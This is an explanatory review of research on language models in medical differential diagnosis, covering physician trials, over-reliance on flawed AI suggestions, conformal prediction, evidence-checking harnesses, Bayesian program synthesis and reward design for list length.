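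Medical students gained more in an earlier trial by some of the same researchers. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. The students with the model took 505 seconds per case, against 287 for the control group. They may have gained more because they had more to learn, or because they spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions, but the two trials differ in too many ways to tell which.

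The average benefit across all such studies is small. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians. An update described in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and estimates the benefit at 0.22 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a normal curve, the average physician with a model would do better than about 59 per cent of physicians without one.

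That estimate is an average, and the benefit varied a good deal with the specialty and the model. Most of the studies were preprints or simulations. The estimate also measures only accuracy, not whether the doctors' lists became too long. The gain is probably real, but a hospital may not get the same gain from the system it buys.

### When the first suggestion is wrong

A confident suggestion could also make a doctor's list worse by pushing out a diagnosis that belonged on it. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors. In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI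 suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who could consult accurate AI advice in all six cases averaged 84.9 per cent on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose advice contained errors in three cases averaged 73.3 per cent. If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, they lowered them by an average of about 23 points per case.

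The ALLIANCE researchers likewise reported substantial over-reliance on the AI. In the AI group, average confidence rose from 39 to 57 per cent while accuracy rose from 22 to 33 per cent, so the gap grew from 17 to 24 points. A doctor who is too sure of the first diagnosis has less reason to keep the others. But MedPage Today reports the same pattern in the control group, so looking anything up may widen the gap.

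These trials didn't count the correct diagnoses that doctors removed from their lists, but McDuff and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. After the internists used the model, 73 of their lists gained the final diagnosis. The total number of lists containing it rose by about 60 to 70, depending on whether specialists or a language model did the grading, so about 4 to 13 lists must have lost it. After search, 37 lists gained it and, by the same calculation, about a dozen lost it. On these cases, doctors using the model added the right diagnosis far more often than they dropped it, and dropped it no more often than doctors using search.

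The internists had written their own lists before they saw the model's, which may have helped them keep some of their own ideas. They also knew that the cases were hard and that they could list up to ten diagnoses. A doctor in a hurry who sees one confidently stated diagnosis at the top of the screen before thinking about the patient could behave quite differently.

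## What makes models better at keeping the right number of diagnoses?

Making a model's lists longer or shorter is easy, but it is harder to make their length depend on whether the evidence supports several diagnoses or settles on one. A method that only changes the average length shifts the criterion described in the scoring section without improving the model's sensitivity. Each method in this section therefore has to improve sensitivity as well as raise a score.

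### Rewording the question

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. *Green Shielding* tests this on HCM-Dx, which contains 2,697 questions that patients had typed into an online medical service. The reference lists include diseases named by at least two of three language models. Another model rewrote each question as a neutral, third-person case summary, without the patient's worries, asides and mixed requests. The table shows how five models' lists changed when they got the rewritten version instead of the original. The last three columns are percentages.

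| Model | Diagnoses named | Named diagnoses that are plausible | Highly likely diseases found | Safety-critical diseases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5 → 3.4 | 78 → 88 | 74 → 51 | 44 → 25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.5 → 3.8 | 84 → 87 | 64 → 51 | 33 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 → 3.6 | 83 → 84 | 68 → 55 | 34 → 29 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 4.6 → 3.5 | 84 → 87 | 66 → 50 | 33 → 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.6 | 81 → 83 | 65 → 47 | 27 → 25 |

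The physicians who originally answered these patients named 2.2 diagnoses on average. Of those diagnoses, 83 per cent were plausible, but they covered only 41 per cent of the highly likely diseases and 17 per cent of the safety-critical ones.

The paper describes the change as a trade-off between precision and coverage, and does not call either version better. Most of the change seems to come simply from shortening the lists. For four of the five models, randomly removing diagnoses from the original lists until they reached the new length would have left coverage of the highly likely diseases within two percentage points of the actual figure. Only GPT-5-mini did clearly better than random removal, cutting its lists by more than half while keeping about two thirds of the highly likely diseases it had found before.

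The rewriting also changed what the models were asked. Every neutral version had to end with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and could not ask for a list of possibilities. Models given that question should list fewer diagnoses, so the shorter lists may have little to do with the removal of worry and asides.

Pushing in the other direction has the expected result. When the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to consider safety-critical diseases, it found more of them, but its average list grew from 3.8 to 8.4 diagnoses. They judged this too long to be useful. (Handler and colleagues' safety prompt had a similar side effect on Grok 3, which abstained more often even when there was a right answer.)

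The reference lists should be treated with some caution. For a 15-year-old boy with hepatitis B and C and an enlarged liver with growths in it, Gemini 3 Pro's list of plausible diagnoses includes liver cancer, cirrhosis, both infections and malnutrition. He could easily have all of these at once, so a long answer here doesn't show that a model is keeping rival diagnoses open. Two clinicians also checked the lists for 50 questions. Both found a safety-critical disease missing from 20 per cent of the lists, and at least one of them found one missing from 56 per cent. A model that correctly names a missing disease may therefore lose marks.

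### Choosing the cutoff from past cases

Even a model that assigns decent probabilities to diagnoses needs a rule for where to end its list. Conformal prediction sets this cutoff using patients whose diagnosis is already known. The resulting list, called a prediction set, is designed to include the right diagnosis with a chosen frequency.

Suppose a clinic wants its lists to contain the right disease 90 per cent of the time, and has 19 past patients. For each one, it looks up the probability the model gave to the disease the patient turned out to have. These are the (invented) results, from highest to lowest:

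0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45, 0.40, **0.30**, 0.05

With *n* past patients and a permitted error rate of α, the cutoff is the number in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil = \lceil 0.9 \times 20 \rceil = 18$$

which here is 0.30. From now on, the clinic lists every disease to which the model gives at least 30 per cent. This works because a new patient of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 20 possible places in this ranking. In 18 of those 20, the probability of the true disease is 0.30 or more, so the list contains it.

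The woman with the depressive episode has probabilities of 56 and 44 per cent, so both disorders go on her list. After a positive interview with her sister, the probabilities are 92 and 8 per cent, and only bipolar disorder stays. The list rightly gets shorter, but only because the probabilities changed with the evidence. A model that gives every patient a probability of one third, like Mistral-7B in the study by Gao and colleagues, would produce equally uninformative lists with any cutoff. The simple version also leaves the list empty when four diseases have 25 per cent each, although this is the patient who most needs a long list.

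*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested the method on 870 exam questions from six medical specialties, each with four options and one right answer. The researchers asked a model every question 20 times and used the share of answers for each option as its probability. They used another 320 questions per specialty to set the cutoff, with a target of 90 per cent.

| Model | Most frequent answer right | Right answer in the set | Average set size | Range across specialties |
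|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7% | 85.5% | 1.08 | 83–90% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 89.7% | 93.8% | 1.18 | 91–97% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 79.9% | 90.1% | 1.40 | 86–92% |

OpenBioLLM, a model tuned for medicine, reached the target by giving longer lists, and roughly one in four of the extra options was right. Llama missed the target by 4.5 points, which is too much to be chance on 870 questions. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. Overconfidence alone can't explain the miss, since an overconfident model ends up with a lower cutoff. More likely, the calibration questions were easier for Llama than the test questions, and the guarantee does not hold when the two sets differ.

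Even when the guarantee holds, it is only an average across patients. If 90 of every 100 patients have a common disease and 10 have a rare one, a method that always lists the common disease and never the rare one meets a 90 per cent target exactly. A hospital could set a separate cutoff for each disease, but the formula needs at least nine past patients with that disease, and many more for a stable cutoff. A cutoff set in a psychiatric clinic is also not guaranteed to meet its target in a general practice, where bipolar disorder is much rarer among people with low mood.

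The same problem gets worse when evidence arrives in steps. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that prefers the question whose answer should leave the smallest prediction set on average. Ideally the 90 per cent guarantee would hold for the particular answers a patient has given, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with each question, and no dataset has enough patients for every one. The guarantee is instead an average over all histories of the same length, so it may not hold for a patient who has given five unusual answers.

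Asking a model the same question 20 times takes a lot of compute, so Testoni and Calixto also tried to estimate its uncertainty from a single answer. They counted the words, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the model's reasoning. A simple regression on these three counts performed almost as well as a method that needs ten answers. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors in both models they tested. More uses of "Wait" were associated with more errors in DeepSeek R1 but slightly fewer in s1.1-32B, so each model would need its own regression.

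### A check before the diagnosis counts

Feng and colleagues found that models answer too early or never, and then built EVD-Harness, a system that separates proposing a diagnosis from submitting it. It does not change the model itself.

Before any patient arrives, a language model compiles a reference wiki from published case reports, excluding those behind the test cases. The most important entries describe two or more diseases that look alike, what they share, and the finding that separates them. After each new finding about a patient, the system retrieves the pages relevant to the candidate diseases, and the model either waits or proposes a diagnosis. The same model reviews each proposal in a separate conversation. The reviewer must identify which findings favour this disease over its rivals and whether any missing information could change the choice, and it must support its answer with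 passages copied word for word from the patient's record. The diagnosis counts only if the reviewer accepts it and an ordinary program confirms that the quotations appear in the record.

In the painful knee case, a model might propose gout after a blood test shows high uric acid. The reviewer would look for a finding that excludes infection, find none, and reply "wait". Two turns later, it could quote the crystals and the negative culture.

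| Model | Right | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 |

These are percentages of all cases. Accuracy rose by between 12.0 and 51.1 points, and there is evidence that the models also timed their answers better. Early and missing answers both fell in all five models, whereas greater caution alone would have replaced early answers with missing ones. The share of answers given exactly at the sufficiency boundary rose from 25–42 per cent to 66–74 per cent. Shuffling the earlier findings changed the outcome in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, down from 29–45 per cent.

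Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, though, and its gain had little to do with checking evidence. It had failed mostly by never answering, apparently because seeing a long record of its own "wait" replies encouraged it to keep waiting. On a subset of 200 cases, its accuracy rose from 37.5 to 75.0 per cent when the researchers showed it only its last two actions and changed the format of its replies, without the wiki or the reviewer. With the complete system, it reached 86.5 per cent. The same two changes slightly lowered the accuracy of the other four models, so their gains must come from the wiki and the reviewer.

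Feng and colleagues separated those two on the same 200 cases. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with the percentage answered too early in brackets.

| Model | Neither | Reviewer only | Wiki only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57.5 (52.5) | 63.0 (47.0) | 72.0 (19.5) | 75.5 (15.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.0 (71.0) | 54.0 (63.0) | 65.0 (24.0) | 68.5 (18.0) |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.5 (50.5) | 50.5 (39.5) | 58.5 (23.0) | 63.0 (14.5) |
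| Kimi K2.6 | 60.0 (50.5) | 66.0 (46.5) | 74.0 (27.0) | 78.0 (20.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 (28.5) | 77.5 (9.0) | 77.5 (18.0) | 86.5 (15.0) |

For every model except Claude, the reviewer alone prevented at most about a fifth of the early answers, while the wiki alone prevented roughly half to two thirds. A second look by the same model does little to prevent early answers if the model hasn't identified which finding would distinguish the diagnoses. Once a wiki page names that finding, the model can detect that it is still missing from the case.

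However, some of the effect is just caution. When the researchers supplied three randomly chosen disease pages, Qwen3.8's wrong early answers fell from 26.0 to 12.5 per cent of cases, but its accuracy rose by only one point. Accuracy rose far more when the pages explained how the candidate diagnoses in each case differed.

The reviewer can also hurt performance. On a set of difficult diagnostic questions that give all the facts at once, the system with the wiki but no reviewer beat the complete system by 2 to 8 points for every model. A rejected answer counts as wrong on these questions because no more findings will follow. The same problem would arise when a doctor has run out of useful tests and has to act on what is known.

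The system never outputs a list of diagnoses, which is the main gap for differential diagnosis. The reviewer considers which competing diagnoses remain, but nobody scored whether it named the right ones. Both the wiki and the test cases also come from published case reports, which tend to include one telling finding, so contrasts compiled from them may help less with ordinary patients. The system also needs a second model call for each proposal, and sometimes a third to repair a quotation, on top of the work of building the wiki.

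### Letting a program do the arithmetic

Models often get the starting probability wrong or update it by the wrong amount. One approach is to have the language model supply the medical knowledge and a program do the calculation. In *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026) have the model write a new program for each patient.

The model first translates each sentence about the patient into a condition that a program must satisfy. It then sketches which diseases could be involved and how they relate to the symptoms, and turns the sketch into code with a probability for each disease and for each symptom given each disease. If the code runs, the computer uses it to simulate patients, discards those who don't match the real one, and counts how many of the rest have each disease.

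One of the programs deals with Sean, a teenage athlete with chest pain, light-headedness and a clicking noise in the chest. These are its figures for the four possible causes, with the result of applying Bayes' theorem to the clicking alone.

| Cause | Starting weight | Chance of clicking | Before the clicking | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports injury | 0.1 | 0.2 | 48% | 67% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.01 | 0.9 | 5% | 30% |
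| Something else | 0.1 | 0.01 | 48% | 3% |
| Heart attack | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.03% |

The clicking makes a collapsed lung a serious possibility but not the leading one, which is the kind of answer a good differential needs. A doctor can also see how the program reached that answer. If 0.9 is too high, the doctor can change it and rerun the program, which isn't possible with a chatbot's "30 per cent".

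The arithmetic is right by construction, but the language model still guesses the numbers that go into it. Collins and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 20 programs for each of four versions of Sean's case, and pooled the 42 that ran. A physician on the team found the results generally sensible, but thought the probability of a heart attack was much too high in two of the versions. "Something else" also took up too much of the total. Only 4 of the 10 working programs for the clicking chest included a collapsed lung. The other six left it out, which gave it a probability of zero that no evidence could raise.

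Collins and colleagues rightly call this a proof of concept, since they did not compare the system with a language model answering directly or test whether the system's probabilities match real frequencies.

### Planning around what an omission costs

Suppose a man has chest pain that is probably acid reflux but might come from blocked arteries in the heart. A system that asks whatever reduces its uncertainty most may keep confirming the reflux. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, instead choose questions by how much they should reduce the cost of the final answer. Their system, CaRDI, gives a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives, and they define the cost as

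$$\text{loss} = \tfrac12 \times [\text{leading diagnosis wrong}] + \tfrac12 \times \frac{\text{weight of reference diseases left out}}{\text{weight of all reference diseases}}$$

Each disease's weight is its probability on the reference list, doubled if the disease is severe. If the list gives reflux 60 per cent, heart disease 30 and a pulled muscle 10, and only heart disease counts as severe, the weights are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.23 for leaving out heart disease and 0.04 for leaving out the pulled muscle.

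CaRDI keeps two sets of probabilities, one for which disease the patient has and one for which diseases belong on the list, and updates both with Bayes' theorem after every answer. Before each question, it simulates possible replies and what it would do next. It stops when the expected fall in loss is smaller than the penalty for asking another question. It also uses a version of conformal prediction to add a safety margin to its estimate of the loss. The margin reduced the share of cases in which the real loss exceeded the estimate from 37 per cent to 7 per cent, while adding about a quarter of a question per patient on average.

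On 490 simulated patients from DDXPlus, CaRDI's leading diagnosis was right about 96 per cent of the time after 3.6 questions. The next most accurate method, which asks questions to reduce uncertainty, was right 87 per cent of the time after 4.0 questions. CaRDI's loss was 0.06, compared with about 0.40 for ACTMED, which had the lowest loss of the other methods.

Much of that last gap comes from the length of the lists. CaRDI named 15.2 diagnoses per patient and ACTMED named 3.8. The formula doesn't penalize extra diseases, so a system could avoid any penalty for omissions by listing all 49 diseases in DDXPlus. When Zhou and colleagues limited both systems to three diagnoses, CaRDI's loss was about 13 per cent lower than ACTMED's, instead of 85 per cent lower.

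They also ran a fairer test of the list itself, keeping the evidence and the leading diagnosis the same and fixing the number of names at five. They filled the remaining places either from CaRDI's second set of probabilities or from the first set weighted by severity. Lists filled from the second set left out about 31 per cent less of the reference weight, so the second set improved the choice of which diseases to keep, independently of how many were kept.

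What CaRDI learned may be specific to the simulator, however. Zhou and colleagues estimated both sets of probabilities from other DDXPlus patients, and the second set came directly from the simulator's lists. Accuracy changed by less than a point when they switched among three language models, which suggests that it depends mostly on these fitted tables. A hospital would need thousands of patients with agreed differential lists to build equivalent tables, and hardly any such lists exist. On MediQ, a set of interactive exam questions where no such tables were available, CaRDI scored 66.9 per cent, against 63.5 for the best rival that also had to ask for its information. The loss there covered only the final answer, so the result doesn't show how well CaRDI produces lists.

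### Changing what training rewards

All of these methods leave the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning could change its behavior by making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Zhou and colleagues mention one medical system, ProMed, that uses this method to teach models to ask informative questions. The effect of reinforcement learning on how many diagnoses a model lists would depend on how the developer writes the reward.

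A reward based on top-1 or top-*k* accuracy would teach a model the habit that the score favours, which is to name one disease or as many as the rule allows. The Brier score suggests a better reward. For each disease the model names with a stated probability *q*, let *o* be 1 if the patient turns out to have it and 0 if not, and let *k* be a small charge for naming it:

$$\text{reward} = o - (q - o)^2 - k$$

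If the true probability is *p*, the expected reward is highest when the model states *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p*² − *k*, where *k* is the penalty for each name listed. Without the penalty, every extra name would add a little reward, so the model would list everything. With a penalty of 0.04, a name is worth including when its probability is above 20 per cent. For the woman from the clinic, the model would list both disorders before the interview with her sister, when their expected rewards before the penalty are 0.31 and 0.19. Afterwards it would list only bipolar disorder, because the figure for depression falls to 0.006. For aortic dissection, a developer could lower the penalty to 0.0001, which moves the threshold to 1 per cent.

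This reward needs only final diagnoses, so it doesn't teach a model to copy a simulator's lists. But one patient's outcome gives very little information about whether 56 per cent was right. Stating 70 per cent instead would lower the expected reward by only 0.02, a difference that would take about 200 patients with the same evidence to distinguish from chance. A simulator can easily generate these patients, but a hospital may need years to collect that many final diagnoses.
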